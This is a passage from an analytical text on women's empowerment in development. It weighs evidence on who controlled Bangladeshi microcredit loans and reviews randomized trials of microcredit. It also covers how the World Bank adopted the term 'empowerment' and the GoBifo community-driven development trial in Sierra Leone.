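Grameen did less than the other three lenders to educate its members about their rights, yet its borrowers had full or significant control of 62 per cent of their loans, against 41 per cent at TMSS, 31 per cent at RD-12 and 28 per cent at BRAC. Most of the Grameen women in the sample had bought livestock, and the bank insisted that they register their purchases in their own names. BRAC was encouraging women to enter better-paid, male-dominated trades, which may have led some of them to lose control of their loans. The samples are too small to rank the lenders with confidence.

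Among 22 male BRAC borrowers, many described loans that did not appear in their groups' records. When asked, they explained that these had been "women's" loans. The women never spoke of their husbands' loans as their own. Some field workers admitted that when they formed a new women's group, they went to the husbands first and promised them credit if they let their wives join.

Other researchers' estimates vary widely, mainly because they measured different things. Rushidan Islam Rahman studied Grameen in 1986 and found that only 12 per cent of women had given up the whole loan. In the mid-1990s, Brooke Ackerly found that about half of Grameen and BRAC borrowers knew the accounts of the business their loan had paid for, though at least 70 per cent worked in it. According to Ngo and Wahhaj, the anthropologist Aminur Rahman found that men used 78 per cent of women's Grameen loans in the one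 village where he did his fieldwork. These studies don't support a national figure, but in each one many women had lost control of at least part of the money.

### Repaying without controlling

Suppose a woman borrows 5,000 taka, to be repaid at 110 taka a week for 50 weeks. Her husband buys a rickshaw with the money, registers it in his own name and drives it himself. Every week he gives her 110 taka from his fares, which she takes to the lender's meeting. By the end of the year the lender has received all 5,500 taka on time, so her repayment rate is 100 per cent and she qualifies for a larger loan. But she has no control over the loan, since she does not choose the rickshaw, work with it, keep its accounts or decide what to do with the fares.

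Her neighbour borrows the same amount, buys a cow, sells the milk and spends the profit as she likes. When the cow falls ill, she misses five payments, and her repayment rate drops to 90 per cent. She therefore looks like the less successful borrower on the lender's books, although only she controlled her loan.

In a third household the husband buys a rickshaw and then refuses to repay the loan. His wife finds the 110 taka each week by selling eggs and setting aside rice that the family would otherwise have eaten. The lender records 100 per cent repayment, as it did for the first woman, though this woman is worse off than before she borrowed.

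The first and third households resemble ones that Goetz and Sen Gupta found. Many women said their husbands willingly gave them the money for the instalments. Others paid with what they earned from selling eggs, fruit and vegetables. In a minority of cases the husband could have paid but refused, and some women who pressed him for the money were beaten.

So the repayment rate does not show whether a woman controls her loan. Lenders found women reliable partly because the women could not leave the village, were easy to frighten, and valued the weekly meeting as one of the few places outside the home where it was considered proper for them to go. These all result from having little power. Other things being equal, a woman with less power would be more likely to repay, so the repayment rate may even be consistently misleading as a measure of empowerment.

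The anthropologist Lamia Karim studied women in Bangladesh who could not repay their loans. She did the research in 1998–99 and 2007 and published it as *Microfinance and Its Discontents* (2011). In *The Hidden Ways Microfinance Hurts Women*, Karim explains that a rural woman is the custodian of her family's honour, and that group lending turned this honour into a kind of collateral. When a woman defaulted, the lender pressed the other members to recover the money or pay it themselves, or risk losing future loans. They shamed her in public, which also disgraced her husband and his family. The lender could therefore collect without legal action, and it left much of the unpleasant work to her neighbours. Acting together gave the members what Rowlands calls "power with", but they used it against a fellow member on the lender's behalf.

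Karim also reports that men controlled the loans in almost 90 per cent of cases, that some men made their wives borrow from several lenders at once, and that some grooms demanded a bigger dowry because the bride could bring in loans. Her fieldwork is good evidence of how the pressure worked, but it cannot show how many of the country's millions of borrowers experienced it.

Rahman's *Micro credit initiatives for equitable and sustainable development*, based on the same village study of Grameen, also found that many borrowers repaid on time by using new loans to pay off old ones, which increased their debts. This weakens the other half of the measure, demand for new loans, because some of that demand came from women who needed to repay their last loan.

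### Evidence that borrowing helped

A second group of researchers studied borrowers' lives instead of their loans and reached much more positive conclusions. *Rural Credit Programs and Women's Empowerment in Bangladesh* (Hashemi, Schuler and Riley, 1996) combined case studies with a survey of Grameen and BRAC members and non-members. It scored each woman on eight measures: freedom of movement, economic security, ability to make small purchases, ability to make large purchases, part in major family decisions, freedom from domination by her family, political and legal awareness, and participation in protests or campaigns. Members of both programmes scored higher than non-members, even after the researchers controlled for each woman's contribution to family income. A woman could benefit from membership even if her husband had taken the loan.

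They thought Grameen did especially well because it concentrated on credit and used rules and rituals skilfully. This finding counts against the view that lending crowds out empowerment. A woman who had rarely left her family compound now went to a meeting every week, sat among women who were not her relatives, and handled money in public.

The women who joined may already have been bolder than those who did not. In the World Bank working paper *Does Micro-Credit Empower Women?*, Pitt, Khandker and Cartwright (2003) point out that Hashemi and colleagues allowed for differences in age, schooling and wealth, but not in character or in how strict a husband was. Even women who had not joined scored higher if they lived in a Grameen village. Grameen members may have influenced their neighbours, or Grameen may have picked villages where women already had more freedom.

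Pitt and colleagues used two features of the programmes to try to get round this. The half-acre limit kept better-off households out, so the researchers could compare the gap between poorer and better-off households in villages with a lender to the same gap in villages without one. Some villages also had only women's groups and others only men's, which helped to separate the effects of lending to women from those of lending to men. In 1998–99 interviewers asked 2,074 couples a long list of questions, putting most of the questions to the wives. The researchers then used factor analysis, which gives more weight to answers that tend to go together, to combine the answers into nine scores on particular topics and one overall score.

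Women who had borrowed more had higher overall scores. They were more likely to buy things without asking their husbands, travel alone, have a close friend outside the family compound, know who their member of parliament was, and vote without their husbands telling them how. Loans to men tended to have the opposite effect. Their wives had less freedom of movement and fewer savings, and suffered more physical abuse. *Empowering Women with Micro Finance* (2006), the journal version, reaches the same conclusions about women's and men's borrowing.

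These results are better evidence than a plain comparison of members with non-members, but less secure than they look. Pitt and colleagues dropped the correction for self-selection on six of the ten scores because a statistical test showed no sign that more independent women had been more likely to borrow. Such a test can easily miss a real bias. Their method comes from an earlier paper by Pitt and Khandker, which found that lending to women raised household spending more than lending to men. Roodman and Morduch (2009) reexamined that paper's data in *The Impact of Microcredit on the Poor in Bangladesh* and doubted that the method had separated cause from effect. Pitt disputed their reanalysis.

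The same survey also confirms what Goetz and Sen Gupta had found. Of the women who had taken loans for a business, only 5 per cent said they alone controlled the money, while 56 per cent said they shared control with their husbands and 38 per cent said their husbands had full control. Among husbands whose wives had small loans, 78 per cent said they had spent the money on their own projects. The optimists and the pessimists could both be right, since a wife may gain some standing because the loan came through her, even if her husband uses it.

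Rushidan Islam Rahman's figures on health spending suggest that this happened. Women who had given their whole loan to a man had 10 per cent less spent on their medical care than women who kept control of theirs. But when the man was the borrower, he spent 74 per cent less on his wife's health. Whether the loan was in the woman's name appears to have mattered more than whether she managed the money, although the families may have differed in other ways.

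### What the borrowers wanted

The economist Naila Kabeer asked why researchers who had studied similar programmes, and sometimes the same ones, disagreed so much. In *Money Can't Buy Me Love?* (1998), she concludes that they differed only partly over the facts. They also had different ideas of what power between a husband and wife consists of, and none of them had based their idea of empowerment on what the borrowers thought. In a 2001 article, *Conflicts over credit*, she calls these different ideas of power the main source of the disagreement.

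The scoring illustrates her point. Pitt and colleagues gave a wife no points for a decision her husband made alone, one point if they made it together and two if she made it alone. A wife who makes every decision jointly with her husband therefore gets half marks. On Goetz and Sen Gupta's scale, a woman who works with her husband in a rice business that he manages has partial control, which they count as a loss. Both scales give the highest rating to a wife who acts independently of her husband.

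In early 1997, Kabeer asked borrowers from another programme, the Small Enterprise Development Project, what the loans had meant to them. Most were women. According to a summary of *Money Can't Buy Me Love?*, the women put great weight on an increased sense of their own worth, which earlier evaluators had underemphasised because they focused too much on individual control. In a passage that Ngo and Wahhaj quote, Kabeer writes that these women wanted more equality within the family rather than more independence from it, because a woman on her own was in a much weaker position. They valued being able to contribute to the household's income.

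Farida, a BRAC borrower whom Goetz and Sen Gupta interviewed, had made a bargain of this kind. Her husband had used her entire loan to take over a piece of land and farm it. She said he would not have let her stay in BRAC otherwise. When the researchers met her, she was waiting for a vegetable-growing class, and she thought the exchange was worthwhile.

Kabeer's objection is good, but borrowers' own views cannot settle the matter either. In Pitt and colleagues' survey, 94 per cent of wives said that their husbands were superior to them "in qualities and education", and a third of those wives explained that it was a woman's lot to be inferior. A woman who believes this may be content with very little. Activists such as Batliwala wanted to change such beliefs. Farida's choice was sensible, but it also shows that her husband could decide whether she went to a class.

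Ngo and Wahhaj predict when a loan will help by treating husband and wife as bargaining over what they earn together. Each spouse's share depends on how well he or she could manage if they stopped cooperating. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that he could earn 40 taka a day working separately and she could earn 20, while together they earn 80. Cooperation gains them 20 taka, and if they split that gain equally, he gets 50 and she gets 30.

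Now suppose she takes out a loan. If they put it into a business that needs them both and their joint earnings rise to 100, the gain from cooperating doubles to 40 and her income rises to 40. But if he puts it into his own trade, so that he could earn 60 without her and they earn 90 together, the gain from cooperating is only 10. She gets 25 and he gets 65, which leaves her with less than before the loan even though the household earns more.

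On this account, joint use of a loan is often the best outcome for a married woman, which fits what Kabeer heard. Investing in her own business also helps her, but only if the business is profitable and her husband has no comparable use for the money. The account also explains why a husband might take over a loan that his wife could have used just as well, since a business of his own makes him less dependent on her.

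### The randomized trials

None of these researchers could decide who was offered a loan. In 2015 the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published six randomized trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Four of the trials (Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Morocco) measured women's power to make decisions or their independence at home, and only the one in Mexico found an increase, which was small. In their introduction to the six papers, Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman judged the effects of microcredit in general to be modestly positive but not transformative.

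*The Miracle of Microfinance?*, by Banerjee, Duflo, Glennerster and Kinnan, reports the best-known trial, which covered 104 poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad, India. The researchers picked 52 of them at random, and Spandana, a commercial lender to groups of women, opened branches there. Households in those neighbourhoods became 8.4 percentage points more likely to have a microcredit loan than households in the others. Existing small businesses invested more and made more profit, but the researchers found no significant change in women's empowerment. Two years later, after lenders had moved into the other neighbourhoods, very few differences remained between the two groups.

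The small difference in borrowing makes the result on women less conclusive than it seems. Suppose taking a loan made a woman 12 percentage points more likely to have a say in large purchases. Only about one household in twelve had a loan because of the trial, so the neighbourhood average would rise by about one point, which a survey could easily miss. The trial is strong evidence against the idea that a new lender transforms the position of women in a neighbourhood, but much weaker evidence about the women who borrowed. None of the six trials took place in Bangladesh, where a weekly meeting may have meant more to women who otherwise seldom went out.

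In a trial published in 2024, the economist Emma Riley returned to the question of who gets hold of the money. She worked with BRAC in Uganda and about 3,000 women who were taking out loans. Some received cash, as usual, while others received the loan in their own mobile-money account, where relatives could not get at it so easily. Eight months later, the second group had about 15 per cent higher profits and about 11 per cent more business capital, and the difference was largest among women whose families had been pressing them to share money. Goetz and Sen Gupta had suspected that lenders could help women keep control of their loans. Riley's result suggests that lenders can do this cheaply, at least where women already run their own businesses.

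Larger claims for microcredit have fared worse. Kabeer's *Renegotiating Patriarchy* (2024) examines the "Bangladesh paradox", in which a country that started with extreme poverty and harsh patriarchy made unexpected social progress, for women as well as for the poor. A popular explanation is that microfinance and family planning empowered women, who then had fewer children. Duvendack and Palmer-Jones (2017) re-examined the evidence and found the links in this causal chain "far from robust".

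### What the lenders rewarded

The evidence suggests that loans helped many women a little, often by raising their standing in the family or getting them out of the house, and left some in debt or in danger. It does not show that credit by itself changes who holds power at home. Kabeer (2005), in *Is Microfinance a Magic Bullet for Women's Empowerment?*, similarly says that microfinance makes a vital contribution to poor women's livelihoods but does not "automatically" empower them. Controlling the loan did not guarantee a good result either. Grameen lent village women about 700 dollars each to buy a mobile phone and sell calls to their neighbours. The women ran these businesses themselves, and according to Karim many did well until other phone companies arrived and undercut them, which left them with the debt.

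Repayment was a bad measure of empowerment, whether or not the loans empowered women. The repayment rate would have looked the same whether every loan in Bangladesh had made a woman more powerful or every husband had taken the money and paid on time. It does measure whether the lender will get its money back, which a lender needs to know because a bank that fails can't lend to anyone.

The trouble came when lenders rewarded their staff for lending and recovering money. Canada's aid agency planned to end its support for RD-12, so in 1993 the programme set out to cover its own costs. Each field officer now had to lend at least 625,000 taka a year to 250 members, and those who lent more and recovered all of it earned a bonus. They earned nothing extra for finding out who had used the loan. BRAC, which was growing fast, cut its preparation for new groups from a year, including literacy lessons,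 to two months. TMSS showed that a lender could act differently. It knew that men often took the money, so it required each woman to keep accounts of her loan even if a man was using it, and encouraged her to make an informal contract with him.

Two cases in Goetz and Sen Gupta's study come close to the test for instrumental capture, because in both the woman's interest and the lender's seemed to conflict. In the first, a woman's husband had taken her loan, refused to repay it and beaten her when she asked for the money. She paid off the loan by selling eggs and chicks, then applied for another. When he came to the office to collect that one too, she told the staff to think of her as "husband-less". They gave her the money and went with her to buy a cow, which she kept close to her house so he could not easily take it.

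The second woman really had no husband, and no children. She worked as a servant and wanted a loan to start a small trading business. Her field worker recommended her, but the office asked how she could run a business without a husband or son, and turned her down. Women on their own were the borrowers most likely to control their loans. The refusal did not lower the lender's repayment rate, which only includes people who get a loan.

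## The World Bank: empowerment in policy papers and village projects

In 2000 the World Bank, which lends to the governments of poorer countries, made empowerment one of the three parts of its strategy against poverty. It also spent tens of billions of dollars on projects that let villagers choose and run local works, partly to give women and other excluded people more say. Critics who read its policy papers concluded that the Bank still used the word but no longer meant conflict over power by it, and some of its own staff partly agreed. But policy papers are weak evidence of what happens in villages. A randomized trial in Sierra Leone, which is better evidence, found that a Bank-funded project gave villages more latrines and midwives' posts but did not change who was in charge.

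### How the Bank took up the word

A 1987 review of World Bank projects, cited by Cornwall and Brock (2005) in *Beyond Buzzwords*, found that few had empowerment as an explicit objective. In the 1980s, "participation" in Bank projects mostly meant that officials consulted villagers or asked them to share the costs. The 1990 *World Development Report*, the Bank's flagship annual publication, proposed to reduce poverty mainly through economic growth, with some investment in people's health and schooling and a safety net for those left out.

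The *World Development Report* returned to poverty ten years later. The 2000/2001 edition, *Attacking Poverty*, treated poverty as more than a lack of income and quoted poor people at length. It recommended promoting opportunity, facilitating empowerment and enhancing security, in that order.

The order was contentious. An earlier draft had put empowerment first and opportunity, which largely meant growth and markets, last. Ravi Kanbur, the Cornell University economist who led the team, resigned in mid-2000, a few months before publication. Newspapers reported that he left because of pressure to give growth more weight, some of it from the US Treasury. The published report kept empowerment but put it second. The change suggests that growth had more powerful supporters than empowerment, though it doesn't prove that the Bank would put growth first whenever the two conflicted.

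Deepa Narayan, a senior adviser at the Bank, led a large study of how poor people saw their own poverty, then turned empowerment into something project staff could use. *Empowerment and Poverty Reduction* (Narayan 2002) describes it as increasing poor people's freedom to choose and act to shape their own lives. Her formal, more specific definition is that poor people gain the assets and capabilities to take part in, negotiate with, influence, control and hold accountable the institutions that affect them. She names four elements that support this: information, inclusion and participation, accountability, and local organizational capacity.

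Suppose a village clinic keeps running out of medicine. Villagers need information about what medicine the government sent and what it should cost. Inclusion would give them a seat at the meeting that sets the clinic's budget. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the missing stock, perhaps because patients grade the clinic on a published report card, one of the sourcebook's tools. With the capacity to organize, patients could complain together instead of alone.

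Much of this would have been familiar to the women of Mahila Samakhya. Local organizational capacity is close to what Rowlands calls "power with". But the sourcebook's approach works best when the problem is a public institution that serves people badly. It fits less well when the problem is an employer who pays part of his workers' wages in liquor coupons, because he isn't providing them with a service they can evaluate. Batliwala's definition covers him because it is about power between individuals and social groups. Narayan's could too, since she wants both formal and informal institutions to change, but she describes that change as making institutions "more responsive" and treating poor people as partners, which doesn't clearly require anyone to lose anything.

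In the preface to a later collection, *Measuring Empowerment* (2005), Narayan blames "inequitable power relations" for keeping people poor however hard they work. She also warns that development agencies will not take empowerment seriously unless someone can measure it. Yet the foreword, by the Bank's president James Wolfensohn, readily returns to the older measures. His reasons for trusting poor people with money include that they repay their loans even in a financial crisis, and that women's credit groups can be a lender's most profitable customers.

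### What the Bank's charter allows

The Bank has a legal reason to be careful about power. Its Articles of Agreement, the treaty that founded it, forbid it to interfere in a member country's politics and allow "only economic considerations" to guide its decisions. A Bank official who wants to fund empowerment therefore has good reason to argue that it will reduce poverty or raise growth. The Bank later made a similar economic case for gender equality.

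The rule also affected how the Bank discussed rights. In 2004 it held a two-day meeting on power with the United Kingdom's Department for International Development (DFID). *Power, Rights, and Poverty* (Alsop, 2004) collects the papers, including one by Caroline Moser, whose five policy approaches were described earlier. Moser observed that the Bank distinguished between promoting human rights directly and indirectly. It claimed to promote them indirectly, arguing that growth fulfils people's economic and social rights.

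But the charter explains the Bank's arguments better than it explains the limits of the Bank's programmes. Land, wages and credit are economic matters, so the requirement to weigh "only economic considerations" would not obviously rule out the land reform Sen and Grown wanted, which would have taken power from landlords. The Bank also supported decentralization and campaigns against corruption, which both affect who governs. Ruth Alsop of the Bank and Andrew Norton of DFID, who introduced the 2004 papers, wrote that how far empowerment intruded on politics depended on how one interpreted the charter.

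Organizations without such a charter also used the Bank's vocabulary. Cornwall and Brock point out that two campaigning charities, ActionAid and War on Want, shared the Bank's mission statement, "For a World Free of Poverty", though the three had very different ideas of what that world would be like.

A more practical constraint is that the Bank works through governments. Alsop and Norton say that changing power relations can be "highly sensitive" for a partner country's administration. DFID also worked with governments and faced much the same problem. A finance minister who would sign a loan for wells and village committees might not sign one that helped tenants organize against landowners, particularly if the landowners supported his party. India's government did pay for such work through Mahila Samakhya, but only for a time.

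### How a word loses some of its meanings

Cornwall and Brock ask what words such as "empowerment" do for the agencies that use them. They build on the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of a "chain of equivalence", a set of words that together suggest a particular meaning.

The process begins with a word that has several meanings. "Empowerment" can mean that landless labourers force a landlord to pay them more, that a shy woman gains confidence, or that a company lets its staff make more decisions. A policy paper then puts the word beside others, such as "participation", "partnership" and "poverty reduction", and readers understand each word in a sense that fits the rest. Forcing a landlord to pay more doesn't fit with "partnership", so that meaning of empowerment fades, while the other two survive. As the list grows, fewer meanings fit all of it, and readers take more of the sense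 from the combination than from any single word.

Without its concern with power, "empowerment" is vague enough for almost everyone to accept, and hard to oppose. A critic can easily dispute the claim that selling off a water company will help the poor, but someone who disputes a plan to "empower" the poor seems to be against them.

"Participation" changed in the same way. In the late 1970s a United Nations research programme defined it as organized efforts by excluded groups to gain control over resources and the institutions that regulate them. The researchers chose the word "control" to rule out schemes that gave people access to a service but no power over it. By the 1990s, participation often meant that citizens could comment on a service as consumers. This later meaning fits more easily with "partnership" because it doesn't involve taking control from one's partner.

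Cornwall and Brock do not think this is irreversible, or that activists should give up the words. They doubt a new word would help, since the Bank could adopt that one too. They think the more combative meanings of "empowerment" might return if activists put it beside "redistribution", "solidarity" and "social justice".

### The poverty papers and a meeting in Uganda

Their main example is the Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper. From 1999, heavily indebted governments that wanted debt relief had to write one of these plans and consult their citizens about it. Each country was supposed to "own" its plan, which would reflect national priorities rather than conditions set in Washington.

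Yet the plans looked much alike. Most had three or four headings that followed the 2000/2001 *World Development Report*. According to David Craig and Doug Porter, whose analysis Cornwall and Brock cite, the plans typically proposed to "facilitate empowerment" by promoting good governance, especially fighting corruption. Less corruption would help a poor woman who has to bribe a nurse, but a government could reduce corruption through better auditing without poor people gaining any control.

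The other words narrowed in meaning in a similar way. Participation meant that officials invited selected civil society organizations to consultations, and foreigners often set the timetable. Views outside the consensus seldom reached the final document. Ownership belonged to a small circle of officials and advisers who knew the vocabulary, and rarely extended to elected politicians. The papers also contained little about how income, resources and power were distributed within a country.

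Brock saw how the language's meaning could change locally when she attended a planning meeting in Uganda. A district planner proudly told her that the process was "participatory" and "bottom-up", but another organizer explained that they were there to tell local representatives what government policy was, so that the representatives could correct their plans to match.

About 120 people attended, perhaps ten of them women. They sat in rows facing a platform of male officials, who spoke in English instead of the local language and wrote on flip charts in letters too small to read from the second row. One man asked what the local authority could do about two broken boreholes in his village. An official demanded to know whether he had made any contribution and whether he really wanted the water, and the man sat down. The planner closed by saying that the main purpose of the meeting was "to own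 these problems".

Brock later met a local civil servant who was on his way to present the plan that came out of the meeting. Only the plan's section on health named a source of funding. The civil servant said nobody had told him how much money there was, and added, "Not all secrets can be revealed to us down here."

The Ugandan meeting illustrates the argument well but does not prove it. Cornwall and Brock acknowledge that it is a single snapshot, and officials have bullied villagers in many places where nobody had heard of a poverty paper. The meeting might have gone just as badly if the documents had used the words "redistribution" and "solidarity". Cornwall and Brock's account of how words lose meanings convincingly describes policy papers, but it is much harder to show that the words affected what anyone did.

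### Staff, local politics and the Bank's own doubts

*Beyond the development text* (Bebbington, Lewis and colleagues, 2007) starts from this gap and examines empowerment in the Bank's projects instead of its publications. It argues that practice depended more on the people running a project, and on local politics, than on the official text. If so, the same vague definition could do good in one place and harm in another, because it would leave a committed manager free to support poor people's organizations and a less committed one free to ignore them.

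Cornwall and Brock accept part of this. They stress that people within a development agency hold different views, and that advocates inside such agencies won "partial victories". A word with many meanings can help these advocates pursue an aim that their superiors might reject if it were stated plainly.

Some of these insiders took part in the 2004 meeting. Alsop and Norton wrote that the "centrality of power is rarely explicitly recognized" in the Bank's lending and analysis. Critics were making much the same point, and the Bank published it. Alsop's team defined empowerment as an increase in people's capacity to make choices and turn them into the results they want. That capacity depended partly on the people themselves and partly on their circumstances, including unequal power.

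Their colleagues' examples were milder. In the foreword, a Bank vice president mentions a Brazilian woman who has a better chance of finding a job once she gets a mailing address, a Bolivian man who can vote once he gets an identity card, and South African slum dwellers who organize to influence policy. All of them gain something valuable, but only the slum dwellers are clearly putting pressure on anyone.

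Several of the invited papers went further. Moser argued that empowering poor people turns a technical agenda into a political one, whether or not the agency admits it. The anthropologist David Mosse compared community-driven development programmes, in which an agency gives villages grants and lets them decide how to spend the money, in two Indian states, Andhra Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh. He found that the ruling party's interests and the existing social order affected how the programmes turned out. Unequal power often shaped how a programme ran, and the programme then tended to confirm that inequality.

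Mosse also saw a problem with accountability, because these programmes often set up new bodies outside the state to run the projects. Citizens have rights against a government, at least on paper, but it is unclear what rights they have against a project committee that may disband when the money runs out.

Jonathan Fox, who studied rural programmes in Mexico, was more hopeful. He thought reform could succeed where officials who wanted it could prevail inside their institutions and poor people had organizations large enough to bargain and to monitor officials. But he expected elites to take over where local power was very unequal.

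By 2004 the Bank had published a clear warning about its own village projects. It kept funding them, and in 2005 it began one in Sierra Leone that researchers could test properly.

### A trial in Sierra Leone

By one estimate, the Bank spent 85 billion dollars on community-driven development programmes over two decades. These programmes aim to provide roads, schools and other public goods, and to make village decisions more democratic.

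A civil war from 1991 to 2002 had left Sierra Leone with few public services. Many scholars thought chiefs and politicians had helped cause the war by excluding young men. The country's 149 paramount chiefs come from hereditary ruling houses and serve for life. They have considerable control over land and labour and run the local courts outside the capital. In much of the country, women cannot become chiefs.

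The project, called GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio), was a government scheme that the Bank funded. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) followed 236 villages in two districts from 2005 to 2009. A random 118 took part, and the other 118 served as a comparison. Each participating village received $4,667 in grants, about $100 per household, and set up a development committee to decide how to use the money. Villages repaired schools, dug latrines, raised goats and trained people in trades such as carpentry and soap making.

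GoBifo required villages to include women and "youths", which in Sierra Leone means adults up to about 35. A village had to show that it was including both groups before it received its next instalment, and one of the three signatories to its bank account had to be a woman. Project staff encouraged women and youths to run their own projects, and field staff recorded how many of them came to meetings and spoke.

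Each GoBifo facilitator covered six villages, living in one and spending about a day a week in each, which added up to roughly six months of help per village. The project spent about as much on training, facilitation and oversight as it gave out in grants.

Measuring who holds power in a village is difficult, partly because people who have just been through a project on inclusion know what answers to give. So the researchers also set the villages three real tasks after the project had ended:

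- They offered each village a choice between a carton of batteries and many small bags of salt, worth about 40 dollars either way, and then stepped back to watch the villagers decide.
- They gave it six vouchers for building materials, each worth about 17 dollars if the village added 33 dollars of its own.
- They left a large plastic sheet as a gift and returned without warning five months later to see who had used it.

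| What the researchers measured | Villages without GoBifo | Villages with GoBifo | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a development committee | 46% | 86% | Yes |
| Had a bank account | 8% | 79% | Yes |
| Had a working latrine | 46% | 67% | Yes |
| Had a working midwives' post | 8% | 25% | Yes |
| Used the building vouchers | 54% | 52% | No |
| Women at the meeting about the gift | 25.0 | 27.0 | No |
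| Women who spoke there | 1.9 | 1.7 | No |

GoBifo did well at the first of its two aims. Villages gained public buildings, traders and household goods, and little money seems to have gone missing. When researchers read out entries from the accounts, villagers confirmed about 86 per cent of them, and the project had signed vouchers for the rest. The average gain across all measures of project delivery, public goods and economic welfare was 0.298 standard deviations (a unit that lets researchers combine unlike results), which is substantial for an aid project.

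GoBifo's average effect on how villages made decisions and worked together was 0.028 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Women did not attend more meetings or speak more often at them. The data from the salt and battery meetings are precise enough to make it unlikely that GoBifo added more than about one woman speaker for every four villages.

GoBifo did little to change who chaired village committees. In villages with and without it, men chaired about 88 per cent of the committees, and about half of the chairs were chiefs or elders. GoBifo did raise the share of committees with a woman treasurer from 31 to 57 per cent. In two of the villages, the chief chose between the salt and the batteries in less than a minute without asking anyone.

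At least while visitors were present, chiefs did not use this control to enrich themselves. Most villages used the plastic sheet for something public, such as drying rice, and fewer than 3 per cent put it on one person's roof. But in the great majority of villages, with or without GoBifo, people kept the sheet in the chief's house. Researchers who looked only for theft would have found little to worry about and missed that villagers had to go through the chief to get the sheet.

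To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers agreed on their main questions with the project's staff in 2005 and fixed the exact measures before they analysed the results. With 334 measures, some were bound to change by chance. The researchers showed the danger by putting together two false accounts from their own data. In one, GoBifo strengthened village institutions, because more people joined women's groups and more villages took minutes at meetings. In the other, it weakened them, because fewer people voted and fewer wanted to join the development committee. An agency that chose its indicators after seeing the results could have published either account. The Bank deserves some credit for helping to pay for a study designed to make a disappointing result hard to hide.

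### Eleven years after the start

Some critics objected that four years was too short to change institutions that had developed over generations. Others reanalysed the data with a more sensitive method and found a positive effect on participation in local governance, though much of that effect came from the committees and plans that GoBifo had set up. Partly in response, the researchers went back to all 236 villages in 2016 with a new colleague, Maarten Voors.

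*Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two thirds of the material gains had survived, leaving an effect of 0.204 standard deviations. This is impressive for aid-funded construction. By comparison, nearly half of the wells that one European donor built in Kenya in the 1980s had stopped working within a decade.

They also found a small positive effect on institutions, of 0.062 standard deviations. Unlike the 2009 estimate, this one is statistically distinguishable from zero, but Casey and colleagues think it is probably too small to matter much in practice. It is also less certain than it looks because the 2016 team, to save money, relied on discussions with local leaders and its staff's observations instead of interviewing households. On the measures collected the same way in both years, the effect was already 0.086 in 2009. The project may therefore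 look slightly better when leaders describe it than when ordinary villagers do, although the researchers note that either group might give flattering answers.

The team also watched each village hold another meeting, this time to nominate five people who could write a proposal for a $2,500 grant. On 13 measures of how villagers did this, including how much women and young people took part, villages that had been through GoBifo did no better than the others. The observed behaviour therefore gives little support for even the small gain in the wider set of measures.

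The later result also doesn't test the original project alone, because from 2010 GoBifo gave 60 of its villages another 1,300 dollars each for activities with young people and kept its staff for years afterwards. The programme cost about 5 million dollars in total.

Before looking at the new data, the researchers asked 126 experts what it would show. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of around 0.25 standard deviations, about four times the actual effect, while nearly half of the academics predicted zero. Officials who believe such projects transform village politics may keep funding them for that reason, though the mistake does less harm if they mainly want latrines and drying floors.

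### Other countries

Reviews of similar programmes mostly agree with the Sierra Leone trial. Katherine Casey's 2018 review, one of several that Casey and colleagues cite, found that these programmes deliver local infrastructure but have little detectable effect on institutions, at least in the short run. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a follow-up eight years after another programme began found that some buildings had lasted, but found no effect on social inclusion or local institutions.

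There are exceptions. In an earlier version of their paper, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) discuss a trial in Liberia where people in some project villages gave more to a common fund in an experimental game and reported fewer tensions between groups, but were no more likely to speak at ordinary village meetings. In Afghanistan, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) studied a programme that required villages to include women in running it. Women there became more mobile, earned more and took part in more social and political activities, but gained no more say over family decisions. Change also came more easily outside the home than inside it for members of Pradan's savings groups in India.

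### Why the chiefs stayed in charge

GoBifo's designers wanted women and young people to gain influence, but they did not specify whose power should shrink, and weakening the chiefs was not one of their aims. The researchers studied the effect on chiefs out of their own interest. Casey and colleagues write that the approach meant "nudging communities toward more inclusion without explicitly challenging elites". They think this may explain why India's reserved council seats achieved more. An Indian quota bars men from an office for a term and gives a woman legal authority over a public budget, whereas GoBifo gave a woman authority to sign for a small grant that lasted only until the money was spent.

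The savings groups and sanghas in India suggest another reason. The women in them met by themselves for months or years before many of them confronted a council or a landlord. GoBifo asked women to speak up in front of the chief from the beginning, in the kind of mixed meeting that Sister Sujita had learned to avoid in Bihar. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differ in many ways and no trial has compared the two methods in the same place.

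Cornwall and Brock's theory partly fits GoBifo, because the project used "inclusion" in a sense that a chief could accept. He could let women attend and sign while still making the decisions himself. But the project's rules were far more concrete than anything in the poverty papers, and its staff seem to have applied them seriously, so vague language was not the main reason for the result. Stricter wording would have helped only if it had led the project to give women some authority that the chief could not take back.

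The project's own records would not have revealed the problem. Villages had good reason to bring women to meetings while the next instalment depended on their attendance, and both GoBifo's files and the researchers' surveys show that most villages followed the rules. The researchers also counted how many women spoke at a meeting held after the grants had ended, where the village would get its salt or batteries whether or not any woman spoke. About 25 women attended a typical meeting, and two of them spoke.

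## Women's empowerment as an investment: "smart economics" and the Girl Effect

GoBifo's designers wanted women to have more say in their villages, whether or not that made anyone richer. In 2006 the World Bank drew up a plan that justified women's empowerment mainly by its economic returns, and the Nike Foundation, the sportswear company's charity, soon began to promote teenage girls as a "high return investment". The people behind these campaigns did not think they were betraying the idea, since they expected finance ministers and companies to pay for equality once they saw how they would benefit. The campaigns did win some money and attention. But the returns are less certain than their backers claimed, and a funder who cares only about returns has no reason to help women when doing so brings none.

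### The Bank's plan

The World Bank published *Gender Equality as Smart Economics* in 2006, after a meeting that February about the United Nations goal of gender equality, which the world was failing to meet. The Bank had paid attention to women in most of its health and education projects, but much less in agriculture, infrastructure and finance. A Bank vice president told the meeting that working in the economic sectors "will give gender issues more traction". The Bank argued that poverty falls and growth speeds up when more women work and earn. It also argued that women's lack of economic power harms children's health and schooling and helps HIV spread.

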